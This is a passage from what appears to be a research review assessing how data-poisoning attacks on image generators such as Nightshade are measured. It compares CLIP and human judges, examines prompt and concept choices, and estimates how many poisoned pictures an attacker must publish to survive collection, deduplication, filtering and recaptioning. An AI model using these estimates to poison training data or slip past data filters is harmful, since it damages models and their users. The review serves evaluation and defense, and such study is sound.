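By the same formula, the gap should reverse for weak attacks, because the classifier's false alarms outnumber its misses when most pictures are fine. With $q$ at 0.93 and $e$ at 0.08, the classifier reports more successes than people do whenever people reject less than about 53% of the pictures. If $e$ is only 0.04, that threshold falls to 36%. CLIP may therefore understate strong attacks and overstate weak ones, which would make the attack appear to improve more slowly with each added poison than it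 does. These thresholds assume that $q$ stays constant, which is doubtful because partly poisoned models may produce more deformed pictures.

The gap could also reverse when the destination is close to the original concept. Shan and colleagues illustrate an attack that turns "sports car" into a Tesla. Many people would accept a picture of a Tesla as a sports car, but a classifier with both labels would count it as a successful attack.

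Art styles are even harder to judge, because most people have no clear idea of what a style like Fauvism looks like. About a quarter of the concepts in Nightshade are styles, and the study didn't require participants to know anything about art. Its human ratings are therefore a weaker standard for styles than for familiar concepts such as "dog", which people can judge well.

CLIP is not an obvious replacement for human judges, though. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) relied entirely on human judges to test tools such as Glaze, because earlier work had found CLIP-based measures unreliable for style. Using their CLIP classifier, Shan and colleagues found that mismatched captions corrupt styles more easily than objects, and suggested that this is because a style fills the whole picture. That may be right, but a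 classifier that confuses similar styles would produce the same pattern. Reporting the classifier's error rates without poisoning, separately for objects and styles, would help settle this.

### How reliable are human ratings?

The reliability of human judges also needs to be checked. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on image generators and found that 17 used no human judges. Of the other 20, only four stated how many people rated each picture, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

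Otani and colleagues also ran experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid tasks. They measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When they asked how well pictures matched their captions and offered generic answer choices, alpha was 0.07. More specific questions and answer choices raised it to 0.26.

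The choice of raters mattered as well. The table shows how four groups rated pictures from Stable Diffusion on a five-point scale.

| Who could take part | Agreement on match | Average rating for match | Average rating for realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with over 5,000 completed tasks and 99% approval | 0.10 | 4.63 | 3.81 |
| The same, in English-speaking countries | 0.26 | 4.18 | 2.83 |
| The same, after passing a short test | 0.40 | 4.23 | 2.71 |
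| Adults with Amazon's "Masters" status | 0.44 | 4.18 | 2.65 |

The least carefully screened group worked fastest, agreed least and gave the highest ratings. In a poisoning study, careless raters like these would make the attack look weaker, because success means a low rating. Nightshade's screening most resembles the second group's, though on a different website. The paper explains its question, scale, pay and screening more fully than most of the surveyed papers but, like them, doesn't report how much its raters agreed.

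These alphas probably understate how well people would agree about poisoned pictures. Otani and colleagues asked about fairly good pictures of complicated scenes, and it is much easier to tell whether a picture shows a chandelier or a bird. People are likely to disagree mainly about partial failures, which are common at the poison counts where an attack is just beginning to work.

Hönig and colleagues also showed each rater two pictures, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Raters judged which picture looked better and, in separate questions, which better captured the artist's style. Because every judgment includes a clean control, raters who are generous or strict in general have little effect on the result. A poisoning study could do the same with pairs from the poisoned and clean models. It would still need a yes-or-no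 question about whether each picture shows the prompted concept, because a preference for the clean picture could reflect anything from a slight loss of quality to the wrong subject in the poisoned one.

Hönig and colleagues used Mechanical Turk workers because most of the artists they approached didn't want to take part in a study that exposed weaknesses in the tools. They argue that ordinary people's opinions also matter because they are the potential buyers of the art. That argument is reasonable for judging commercial harm to an artist, but the workers' opinions don't establish that a picture is in a particular historical style.

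### Is it circular to judge with CLIP?

Researchers used CLIP to build many of the generators that they now evaluate with it. Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder, and the LAION datasets contain only web images whose CLIP scores indicated a close enough match with their captions. A generator might therefore produce images that score better with CLIP than with human judges.

Otani and colleagues found that LAFITE, a generator trained with CLIP in its objective, had the highest CLIP score of anything they tested. It scored 0.82 on the multiplied scale, compared with 0.78 for Stable Diffusion and 0.76 for real photographs. People ranked the three in the opposite order, rating the match with the caption at 3.73 for LAFITE, 4.35 for Stable Diffusion and 4.78 for the photographs.

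Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder, so CLIP scores may favor its images. Its developers didn't train it to raise its CLIP score, however, and any advantage shared by the clean and poisoned models mostly cancels out when a study compares them. Errors shared by the generator and the judge are a greater concern. For example, if CLIP's text encoder represents two words almost identically, the generator may mix up their pictures and the CLIP classifier may fail to detect the error.

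The circularity is more direct in Ding and colleagues' theory of model implosion. They use CLIP to measure both how badly the training pairs are mismatched and how badly the trained model performs. Some of the close relationship between the two could come from using the same instrument twice. In their ImageNet experiment, they scored the results with ResNet-50 instead. Accuracy across all 1,000 classes still fell from 73.5% to 17.1% as the mismatch rose, so the relationship isn't just a product of CLIP's scoring.

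Nightshade's human study is the best answer to the objection that using CLIP to evaluate the attack is circular. The human judges played no part in training the generators, and they found at least as many failures as CLIP did.

### Judges that answer questions

Newer automatic judges use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture. The simplest kind, VQAScore, scores a picture by the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the caption describes. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with human ratings on three collections of generated pictures. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when the judge ranks the pictures exactly as people do and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

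| Judge | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| VQAScore, original 2024 model | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Depict with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Other recent studies also found weak agreement between CLIP scores and human judgments. *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) found a correlation of 0.17 with expert ratings, ranging from 0.13 to 0.25 for individual experts. *KnowVis* (2026), which tests whether images depict facts about the world correctly, found correlations from −0.12 to 0.22, with negative values for formal science. Its own question-answering judge agreed more closely with people in all three fields it covered.

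These figures are evidence against using the CLIP score to detect partial damage or to judge longer prompts where the dog is only one part of the scene. They don't show that CLIP is bad at telling dogs from cats, because the collections test details such as counts, positions and factual accuracy, which are much harder for CLIP than naming the main object.

Depict, the method Ramos and colleagues propose, also fixes a problem that matters for poisoning. Many judges break a caption into yes-or-no questions and assume that "yes" is always the right answer. Depict answers each question twice, once from the picture and once from the caption alone, and scores how well the answers agree:

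$$a = p_v p_t + (1-p_v)(1-p_t)$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of "yes" given the picture and $p_t$ the probability given the caption. (The formula is slightly simplified, since the actual method allows for answers other than yes and no.) Suppose the prompt was "a photo of a dog", the question is "Is there a cat?" and the poisoned model has drawn a cat. Then $p_v$ might be 0.95 and $p_t$ 0.02. If "yes" were always treated as the correct answer, the score would be 0.95, while the Depict score is 0.07. On prompts containing a negation, this change raised accuracy from 19% to 88%.

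Some attacks can only be measured by checking for something the prompt never mentioned. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues poisoned models so that they added a company's logo to otherwise normal pictures. The CLIP score only fell from 0.314 to 0.313, because a picture of a backpack with a logo still matches a prompt for a backpack. They measured success by using one program to find possible logos and another to compare them with the real one. This method found the logo in 45% of SDXL's pictures when every training picture contained it.

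Jang and colleagues showed pictures that their detector had marked as successes to people and, separately, to GPT-4o, and both confirmed that the logo was there. This checks for false alarms but not misses, since nobody reviewed the pictures the detector had not marked. They mention that highly stylized logos may escape detection, so the true success rate could be higher than 45%.

A better test would have people judge both the pictures that the automatic check marked as successful attacks and those it didn't. For an attack that turns dogs into cats, a question-answering model could check every picture for a dog, a cat and obvious deformities. People could then answer the same questions for 400 pictures, half chosen at random from the marked successes and half from the rest. With three raters per picture, this takes 1,200 ratings, a third of the number in Nightshade's study. The results would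 show roughly how many marked successes were wrong and how many successes the model missed, and these estimates could be used to correct the automatic count. The raters should also see unlabeled pictures from an unpoisoned model, mixed in with the others, to measure how often people reject pictures that poisoning hasn't affected.

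## How does the choice of concepts and prompts shape the reported strength?

Researchers choose which concepts to attack, what to turn them into and how to word the test prompts before anyone judges an image. Nightshade's success rate hardly changes when a short prompt is reworded, but it is about ten percentage points lower on long prompts. It probably varies more between concepts than the published averages show.

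### Which concepts did Nightshade attack?

Shan and colleagues describe their 121 concepts as 91 objects from the COCO image collection, 20 historical art styles and 10 digital art styles. Their appendix's list of "all the concepts" instead contains 93 objects, 27 historical styles and no digital styles, for a total of 120. Eight of the objects are not COCO categories: "house", "pyramid", "mushroom", "panda", "lawyer", "astronaut", "whale" and "castle".

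The eight extra words can't have changed the average much. Even if they were 20 points easier to poison than the COCO words they displaced, they would raise the average by only 1.3 points. The discrepancy matters more to anyone repeating the study, who would have to guess which list is right.

Nearly all the objects are everyday things that are easy to photograph and name. Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney could use poisoned pictures to protect "Cinderella", but their list of objects contains no fictional characters. A character may have few related images in the training data, which would help the attacker. But those images also tend to look alike, which could make the clean association stronger.

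### What an average over 121 concepts hides

Mismatched captions corrupted styles more easily than objects on all four models, and the average combines the two groups:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{91\,s_{\text{object}} + 30\,s_{\text{style}}}{121}$$

The paper doesn't give separate rates for objects and styles when the images are perturbed, but the formula limits how far apart they can be. If the average is 75%, roughly what 50 perturbed images achieved, and the attack always succeeds on styles, the rate for objects is 67%. If the average is 91%, the rate for objects is at least 88%.

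Individual concepts can differ much more. An average of 91% could mean that every concept fails about 91% of the time, or that 111 concepts fail 99% of the time and the other ten never fail. The average wouldn't help someone who wants to protect one of those ten.

Shan and colleagues tested the mismatched-caption attack on 15 objects, using the model they trained from scratch, and found that it worked better on concepts that were rarer in the training data. They measured rarity in two ways. Word frequency is the share of captions that contain the word. Semantic frequency also counts captions with related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", defined as words within a fixed distance in the space of CLIP's text encoder. The attack's success followed semantic frequency much more closely than word frequency.

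The same word can look very different under the two measures. The table uses Shan and colleagues' frequencies for four words that are common in prompts on Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The last two columns assume an update corpus of 100,000 pairs with the same mix as LAION-Aesthetics.

| Concept | Word frequency | Semantic frequency | Related clean pairs in the update | Share made up by 100 poisons |
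|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 3,280 | 3% |
| Sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% | 980 | 9% |
| Fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 47 | 68% |
| Alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 12 | 89% |
| Average attacked concept | Not given | 0.16% | 164 | 38% |

"Fantasy" appears in more captions than "sculpture", but "sculpture" has about 21 times as many related images. If the damage depends on semantic frequency rather than caption frequency, 100 poisons should harm "fantasy" far more than "sculpture", and may do very little to "portrait".

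### Weighting concepts by how often people ask for them

Nightshade's average gives "hair drier" the same weight as "cat". That is reasonable for studying how poisoning works, but it doesn't estimate how many users would get a wrong picture. For that, each concept's success rate $s_c$ needs a weight $w_c$, its share of all requests:

$$S_{\text{use}} = \sum_c w_c s_c$$

If popular concepts are harder to poison, the attack's success rate is lower when weighted by how often each concept is requested than when averaged equally across concepts. As an invented example, suppose ten popular concepts account for half of all requests and the attack succeeds on them 60% of the time, while it succeeds on the other 111 concepts 94% of the time. The plain average is 91% and the weighted one is 77%.

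Popular words seem to have more clean data. Shan and colleagues give frequencies for ten common Midjourney words, including the four in the table. The ten words have a mean semantic frequency of 0.83%, five times the average for the attacked concepts. Six of them are above 0.2%, while more than 92% of the nouns in LAION-Aesthetics are below it. Ten words are a small sample, but they suggest that weighting concepts by use would lower the success rate for objects.

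Styles could pull the other way. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, studied millions of prompts that people had typed into Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and an earlier latent diffusion model. Among the 50 most frequent terms, 25 described the form of the picture and only nine its subject. Users also often named artists. Poisoning a style affects those prompts too: after Shan and colleagues poisoned art styles in SDXL with 200 samples each, prompts that named only an artist known for the style failed 92% of the time. (They don't say how often a clean model fails this test, and many artists worked in several styles.)

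The common form terms are words such as "detailed", "painting" and "render", not "Fauvism". None of the nine subject terms, which include "portrait", "face", "background" and "man", is on Nightshade's printed list. Reweighting the existing 121 concepts would therefore still leave out much of what people type.

The weights should probably be based on how many people used a prompt, not how many times it was entered. In the Stable Diffusion log that Xie and colleagues analyzed, the most frequent prompt appeared 1,010 times, but one person entered it every time. "Dream" appeared 149 times and came from 133 people.

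### Does it matter whether the poisoned words are common?

Ding and colleagues tested whether the frequency of the poisoned nouns affects damage to the whole model. They poisoned the 500 most frequent nouns in one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the nouns ranked 1,501 to 2,000 in another. They then tested both copies on the unpoisoned nouns ranked 501 to 1,000. Utility, the share of pictures that matched the prompt and looked good enough, was 37.5% for the first copy and 39.2% for the second.

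If they generated five pictures per noun, as in their other tests, each figure comes from 2,500 pictures, and a 1.7-point gap could easily be chance. So an attacker who wants to ruin a whole model doesn't seem to need the most popular words. This fits Ding and colleagues' theory that the damage depends on how badly the training pairs are mismatched overall.

The experiment used only unpoisoned words, so it doesn't show whether less common words are easier to poison. It also didn't include very rare words, since the noun ranked 2,000th is still in the most frequent fifth of object nouns in LAION-Aesthetics.

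### The choice of destination

Nightshade's introduction gives the example of turning "car" into "cow", which almost any judge would notice. Turning "dog" into "wolf" would be much harder to score.

In their main experiments, Shan and colleagues chose each destination at random from the same list and category, pairing objects with objects and styles with styles. Ding and colleagues also chose destinations at random, from the pool of nouns they were poisoning. Most random pairs of objects look very different.

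The list also affects the score because it supplies the classifier's labels, so a picture of the destination always has a correct label available. If an attacker instead made "dog" produce wolves, which aren't on the list, the classifier would probably label many of them "dog", and the attack would count as a failure.

Suppose the poisoned model draws the destination 90% of the time, and the classifier gives a wrong label to 8% of the other pictures. If the classifier mistakes a distant destination for the original concept 1% of the time, the measured success rate is 90%. If it mistakes a close one 30% of the time, the rate is 64%, although the attack has changed just as many pictures. (These error rates are illustrative.)

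Random choice produces some close pairs, especially among styles. The printed list has 26 possible destinations for "Cubism", including "Analytical Cubism" and "Synthetic Cubism". A perfectly successful attack with one of those two destinations could get a low score.

Distance may also affect the strength of the poison. The attacker can change a perturbed image only slightly, and it may be harder to give a photograph of a car the latent of a cow than that of a truck. If so, a more distant destination weakens the poison but makes its successes easier to see. Ding and colleagues suggest that choosing destinations better could strengthen perturbed-image attacks, but leave this to future work.

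A random choice gives a fair average, as in the classifier studies that sample their targets, but real attackers would pick whatever works best. An experiment could attack the same 20 concepts twice, once with a close destination and once with a distant one, and have the judge check for both the original and the destination. That would show how much of any difference comes from the poison and how much from the scoring.

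### From "a photo of a dog" to richer prompts

By default, Shan and colleagues prompted the model for "a photo of" an object or "a painting in" a style. These prompts probably show the attack close to its strongest, because they are very similar to the captions from which the model learned the wrong association. The researchers drew the captions for the perturbed images from the 5,000 real captions most similar to the concept's name, and the test prompts contain little besides that name.

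They also tried four kinds of richer prompt on SDXL models poisoned with 200 samples per concept, generating five pictures for each prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Prompts per concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | A photo of a dog | 1 | 91% |
| New setting | A dog in Amazon rainforest | 20 | 90% |
| New viewpoint | Back view of a dog | 4 | 91% |
| Artist's style | A dog in style of Van Gogh | 195 | 90% |
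| Changed property | A blue dog | 100 | 89% |

This is good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on the exact words "a photo of". A developer couldn't defend against it by adding a setting or a color to each prompt.

The richer prompts are still short, and the poisoned concept is always the main subject. The templates also suit objects better than styles, since "a blue Cubism" makes little sense, and the paper doesn't explain how it handled styles. As in the transfer tests, using 200 poisons may hide differences that would appear at lower counts.

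Shan and colleagues ran a harder test using 20 prompts from Midjourney's showcase, each more than 30 words long, with the original subject replaced by the poisoned concept. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. If the true figure is close to 80%, the attack's failure rate roughly doubled, from 9% to 20%.

That comparison is loose because the paper doesn't give the poison count for the long prompts and uses only 20 prompts. If success had a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 9 points either side of the average.

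The test also lacks a control in which an unpoisoned model gets the same prompts. One prompt asks for a hyperrealistic version of the concept "with white and blue body", a description written for another subject. An unpoisoned model might struggle to draw recognizable broccoli from it. If the unpoisoned model failed on 30% of these prompts, a measured attack success rate of 80% would mean the poison had spoiled 71% of the pictures that would otherwise have been right.

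### How do these prompts compare with what people type?

The 30-word prompts that Shan and colleagues call "extremely long" are close to the average length in logs of user prompts. Xie and colleagues found a mean length of 27 terms on Midjourney and 30 on Stable Diffusion, with medians of 20 and 26. These counts include commas, so the word counts are somewhat lower. *Tailored Visions* (2023) reports an average of 27.5 words in another collection of user prompts, and *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) found a median of 23 words in Stable Diffusion prompts for pictures of men and women.

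Short prompts are common too. *DiffusionDB* (2022), which describes the Stable Diffusion log that Xie and colleagues used, found that the most popular lengths were around 6 to 12 tokens (words or parts of words). A realistic test would therefore need both the short template and the long prompt, and the success rate on long prompts should get much more weight than Nightshade gives it by reporting it in an appendix.

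Users' vocabulary also differs from that of training captions. Xie and colleagues compared the logs with a million captions from LAION-400M, an earlier web collection, and found that the captions contained only 43% of the distinct terms in the Stable Diffusion log and 26% of those in the Midjourney log. Some of the missing terms are probably misspellings or software settings, but the gap is large enough that captions are a poor substitute for users' prompts.

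These logs mostly date from 2022, and people now write differently. Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, collected more than 31,000 prompts from social media posts about GPT-4o's image generator. They found more natural sentences than in the older collections, which are full of art keywords, and new kinds of task, such as translating a product label or drawing a receipt with a given total. Many requests also include a picture to edit. Someone who uploads a photograph of their dog relies much less on what the model has learned about the word "dog", and no published Nightshade test covers that case. (People post their most inventive results, so this collection isn't a fair sample of everyday use either.)

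Another gap is the lack of success rates for prompts that combine several concepts. Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" toward "cat" and "fantasy art" toward "impressionism" in one model, and a prompt containing both produced cats in an impressionist style. Ding and colleagues tried prompts such as "a photo of dog wearing hat" on models with many poisoned concepts. Both papers show only example pictures. Calculating a rate would require a rule for what counts as success, since a picture might show the hat correctly but put it on a cat.

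The studies also have not tested prompts that a language model rewrites before the generator receives them, a setup that Ge and colleagues include in their comparison. Rewriting could replace the poisoned word, and Shan and colleagues' results for neighboring concepts give some idea of the effect. With 100 poisons in SDXL, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the poisoned concept itself, 76% on the five or so nearest concepts, 69% on the next 13 and 22% on the 52 after those. Changing "dog" to a close synonym would therefore preserve most of the damage, while a looser paraphrase might avoid it. The effect of the extra description that a rewriter adds is unknown.

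### Would another prompt set change the conclusions?

Research on ordinary image generators shows that the choice of prompts can change which model scores best. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people rate four models on two sets of about 1,000 prompts, one taken from existing collections and the other built to cover specific skills such as counting and rendering text. SDXL had the highest average on the first set, and Muse, a Google model, had the highest on the second. When raters checked prompts word by word, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.86 on the first set, almost level with SDXL, but 0.61 on the second, the lowest of the four.

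Prompt length and language can also change which model ranks higher. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote short and long versions of 600 prompts in English and Chinese for *UniGenBench++*. On the short English prompts, Imagen 4.0 scored 86% and Z-Image scored 78%, but on the long ones Z-Image scored 87% and Imagen 4.0 scored 85%. Switching between English and Chinese moved one model 20 places in a ranking of 35.

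Large differences between models usually persist when the prompts change. When Wang and colleagues had a different language model write a new set of prompts, the ranking of ten generators correlated with the original at 0.93. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) found the same results after cutting its set of concepts to 74. With even smaller sets, fewer differences were statistically significant, but the order never reversed. Small differences are less stable. In *Scalable Question-Centric Text-to-Image Evaluation* (2026), most pairs of models kept a clear order when the prompts were resampled, but the leader came first in only 55% of the samples.

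These studies all compared models rather than attacks, but the same distinction should apply to poisoning. Attacks with perturbed images needed several times fewer samples than attacks with mismatched captions, and a different prompt set is unlikely to reverse that. An exact threshold such as "fewer than 100" is more likely to change with the prompts. On SDXL, doubling the number of poisons from 100 to 200 raised the success rate from 85% to 96%, so a prompt set that lowered the rate by 11 points would cancel that gain.

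### One poisoned model, two success rates

Suppose a team poisons "dog" in one model, then tests the model with two sets of 100 prompts. The numbers below are illustrative, although the first two success rates resemble Nightshade's.

| Kind of prompt | Success rate | Prompts in set A | Prompts in set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with a dog as the only subject | 91% | 80 | 25 |
| Long, with a dog as the main subject | 80% | 20 | 40 |
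| A related word, such as "husky", without "dog" | 75% | 0 | 15 |
| A dog among several other objects | 50% | 0 | 20 |

The success rate for set A is

$$0.80 \times 91 + 0.20 \times 80 \approx 89\%$$

and for set B it is

$$0.25 \times 91 + 0.40 \times 80 + 0.15 \times 75 + 0.20 \times 50 = 76\%$$

Both sets are defensible. Set A tests whether the poison changed the meaning of "dog", so it minimizes other influences. Set B estimates how often people who want a picture of a dog would get something else. If the team had set a success threshold of 80% in advance, the attack would pass with set A and fail with set B.

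Publishing the success rate for each kind of prompt would largely solve this problem, because readers could then decide how much weight to give each kind. This would take little extra work, since testing more prompts requires no further training. Researchers could take prompts containing the poisoned word from the 1.8 million in *DiffusionDB*, add newer ones, and run them through both the poisoned model and a clean copy with the same random seeds.

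## What can be inferred about production image generators?

The researchers in the experiments described so far put their poisons directly into the training data, which someone who posts pictures on the web can't do. A posted picture affects a production generator (one that a company offers to the public) only if seven things happen, and the poisoning studies cover some of these better than others.

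| Step | Treatment in the poisoning studies |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes enough poisoned pictures | Assumed |
| The developer collects them | Assumed, apart from one study of CLIP |
| They survive deduplication and filtering | Filtering tested, deduplication left out |
| Their captions name the concept | Tested with older captioning models |
| The model trains on them often enough | Fixed by the experimenter |
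| The effect outlasts later training | Tested with random clean pairs, and in one example with preference tuning |
| Users see the effect | Left out |

An attacker can make up for losses in the early steps by publishing more pictures, but losses after training are harder to make up because the attacker cannot measure them.

### What developers disclose

Public knowledge of the middle steps comes mostly from surveys and open projects. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveys the documentation of 13 generators released between 2022 and 2024. The survey found nothing concrete about the training data or captions of three of them, SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX. The documentation for nine of the other ten mentions pictures from the internet. Every documented model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 uses captions written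 by a vision-language model, and only OpenAI and Google used their own captioning models.

Google's report on *Imagen 3* (2024) describes several rounds of filtering. The company removes unsafe, violent, low-quality and AI-generated images, then removes duplicates and gives similar images less weight. It pairs each remaining image with its original caption, which may be alt text (the description a web page stores with a picture), and with captions written by its Gemini models.

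Open projects from 2026 give more detail. *MONET* (2026), a public training set, began with 2.9 billion image-text pairs and ended with 103.8 million after filtering, deduplication, recaptioning by several models and the addition of synthetic data. Before fine-tuning, *LLaDA-Image* (2026), an open training recipe, discards images that score low for aesthetics or technical quality. Two Qwen models then write captions from the image alone, and one of them rejects any that mention things the image doesn't show.

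Generator design has changed too. *The Alignment Illusion* surveys 14 generators released from mid-2023 to December 2025. It classes SDXL, DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 with the older U-Net design, and Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image, Seedream 4.0 and HunyuanImage 3.0 among the diffusion transformers, whose denoising network uses the same architecture as language models. Preference tuning, which trains a generator toward pictures that people prefer, was not reported for any of these models before May 2025, but it is reported for all those with public technical reports since August 2025. The survey leaves open whether Imagen 4, Flux.2, Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT Image 1.5 had it.

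OpenAI has also built image generation into a multimodal model. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, describe GPT Image 1 as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. They add that its architecture and training details are unknown.

Outsiders don't know where the leading closed generators' training images come from, how many show a given concept, which filters the developers run, which image encoder each model uses (if it has one in the Stable Diffusion sense), how often it trains on each image-caption pair, or whether a new version continues from the old weights. Estimating how many poisoned images an attack on such a model would need would require nearly all of this information.

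In the one direct comparison, a diffusion transformer was at least as easy to poison as the other models tested. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three checkpoints on the same poisoned data. Mismatched captions succeeded 85% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 93% on SDXL and 100% on FLUX, the only diffusion transformer of the three.

### How many pictures must someone publish?

Let $c$ be the share of published poisons that the developer collects, $s$ the share of those that survive deduplication and filtering, and $k$ the share of the survivors whose captions name the concept. For $T$ poisons to reach training, the attacker must publish

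$$P = \frac{T}{c \, s \, k}$$

*MONET* gives a real value for $s$ of 3.6% (103.8 million out of 2.9 billion). The other values in the table are invented, and $T$ is 100.

| Situation | Collected | Kept | Caption names the concept | Pictures to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-scale crawl, *MONET*'s survival rate | 10% | 3.6% | 90% | 30,900 |
| Web-scale crawl, polished artwork | 10% | 30% | 90% | 3,700 |
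| Small firm collecting from a few art sites | 80% | 50% | 90% | 280 |

The 3.6% figure slightly overstates the survival rate because the final set includes synthetic additions. It is probably too low for good artwork, since aesthetic filters are meant to keep attractive pictures. The table shows that "100 poisons" can mean publishing a few hundred pictures or tens of thousands, depending on who is collecting them.

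Finding 30,900 different pictures of dogs would be harder than perturbing them. Shan and colleagues needed 94 seconds to make one perturbed image on an Nvidia Titan RTX, so 30,900 would take about 34 days on one such processor. The pictures have to be different because near-duplicates may be removed before training. *GPIC* (2026), a corpus of permissively licensed images, removes every cluster of pictures whose similarity score is at least 0.9625, and clusters of five or more whose score is at least 0.9. An artist who posted one poisoned painting on ten sites would therefore gain little from the extra copies, as would a film studio that poisoned many near-identical stills of one character. Neither Nightshade's tests nor those of Wu and colleagues include deduplication.

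The right value of $T$ also depends on the training run. For a model trained from scratch, the section on continued training gives an estimate of about 2% of the concept's clean pairs. A corpus of *MONET*'s size would have about 170,000 clean pairs for an average concept if it had the same mix as LAION-Aesthetics. Two percent of that is 3,400 poisons, and at the rates in the table's first row, someone would have to publish about a million pictures to get that many into the corpus.

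Filtering that removes clean and poisoned pairs at the same rate doesn't change the concept share, so it doesn't weaken the attack if success depends on that share. A filter lowers the share only if it removes poisoned pairs at a higher rate than clean ones.

### Can an attacker make sure of collection?

The best evidence on collection comes from an attack on CLIP-style models. Web datasets such as LAION-400M list captions and image addresses, and some of the domains in those addresses have expired. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that $1,000 would buy enough of these domains to change the pictures behind chosen captions. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP model on the result. They succeeded in 60% of attempts to make the model misclassify one particular picture.

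That is evidence that poison can get into an existing list and still have an effect among 400 million pairs. But the attack had a much narrower goal than changing what "dog" means, and a developer who writes new captions would replace the ones the attack relied on.

Artists usually post new work at new URLs, which an existing list of image URLs can't contain. More than 2.8 billion of *MONET*'s raw pairs come from LAION, COYO and CC12M, all compiled before Nightshade's public release in January 2024. Images poisoned since then could enter such a corpus only by replacing older ones at the listed URLs. They can reach a developer that runs its own crawler much more easily, but the closed developers don't publish when or where they crawl.

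### What happened when the Nightshade team tried to filter the poison

Shan and colleagues tested an alignment filter, which scores how well each caption fits its picture and discards low-scoring pairs. At a setting that also discarded 10% of clean pairs, the filter caught 89% of the poisons with mismatched captions but only 47% of the perturbed images. Removing everything it flagged lowered the success rate of the perturbed-image attack by less than four percentage points.

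The drop was small partly because the test began with 300 poisons per concept. A filter that catches 47% leaves 159, enough for the attack to work nearly as well as before. If the test had started with 100, only 53 would have remained, and the success rate with 50 poisons is 70–80%. The test therefore shows that this filter has little effect when an attacker has more poisons than needed, but it would have a larger effect on an attacker using close to the headline number.

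The filter's reported precision, the share of flagged pairs that are poison, is 63%. It depends heavily on the test data. If $\pi$ is the poisoned fraction of the corpus, $r$ the share of poisons the filter catches and $f$ the share of clean pairs it wrongly flags,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With $r$ at 0.47 and $f$ at 0.10, a precision of 63% means that more than a quarter of the test pairs were poisoned. In a corpus where one pair in 30,000 is poisoned, only about one flagged pair in 6,400 would be poisoned. Shan and colleagues worry that false alarms would make the developer lose valuable unusual pictures. This loss would be serious for a small collection, but less so for a developer whose ordinary quality filters already throw away 96% of the data. Such a developer could tolerate a much stricter alignment filter, which would catch more of the poison, though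 how much more isn't known.

Another defense, discarding the pairs on which a clean model had the highest loss, also caught 47% of the poisons and lowered the attack's success rate by less than five points. Searching for unusual gradients caught fewer than 32%.

Watching for a sudden rise in a concept's frequency did not work as a way to detect poisoning. Between two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%, and adding 300 poison samples usually caused a smaller change than that. Random variation is smaller in a larger corpus, however. For a concept with 986,000 pairs it would be about 0.1%, so a 2% rise from poisoning could stand out if nothing else had changed, but much else changes between real crawls, including the news.

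### Do new captions remove the poison?

Many developers now replace web captions. Shan and colleagues also tested this by using BLIP, a captioning model, to write a new caption for every picture and then training on the new pairs. This weakened the attack by less than six points, because BLIP usually still named the poisoned concept or something related to it.

Replacing BLIP, which is now old, with a better captioner shouldn't help much against this kind of poison. A perturbed picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, so a captioner that matches human descriptions more closely will more reliably produce the caption "dog", which is what the attacker needs. When people corrected Qwen3-VL's captions for *GPIC*, the common errors were in counts and spatial relations, and a captioner that makes those errors can still name the main object. These image-caption pairs should also pass the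 second check in *LLaDA-Image*, since their captions are accurate.

However, the captioner replaces mismatched captions with correct ones, as Wu and colleagues explain. Nightshade's results for mismatched captions therefore provide little evidence about the risk to a developer who captions every picture by machine. A developer who keeps the original captions alongside the new ones, as Google did for Imagen 3, remains partly exposed to them.

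New captions could still weaken perturbed images in two ways that nobody has tested with Nightshade. First, the attack uses short captions focused on the concept, while those in *LLaDA-Image* describe the subjects, actions, scene and style, so "dog" becomes one word among dozens. Second, a captioner may not use the attacker's word. It will recognize a dog, but it may describe a painting as "a colorful digital illustration" without naming the artist or the movement. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* advises artists to put the poisoned word in the alt text, the caption or somewhere near the picture, but a developer who writes captions from the picture alone won't use that text.

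### Does the perturbation suit the encoder?

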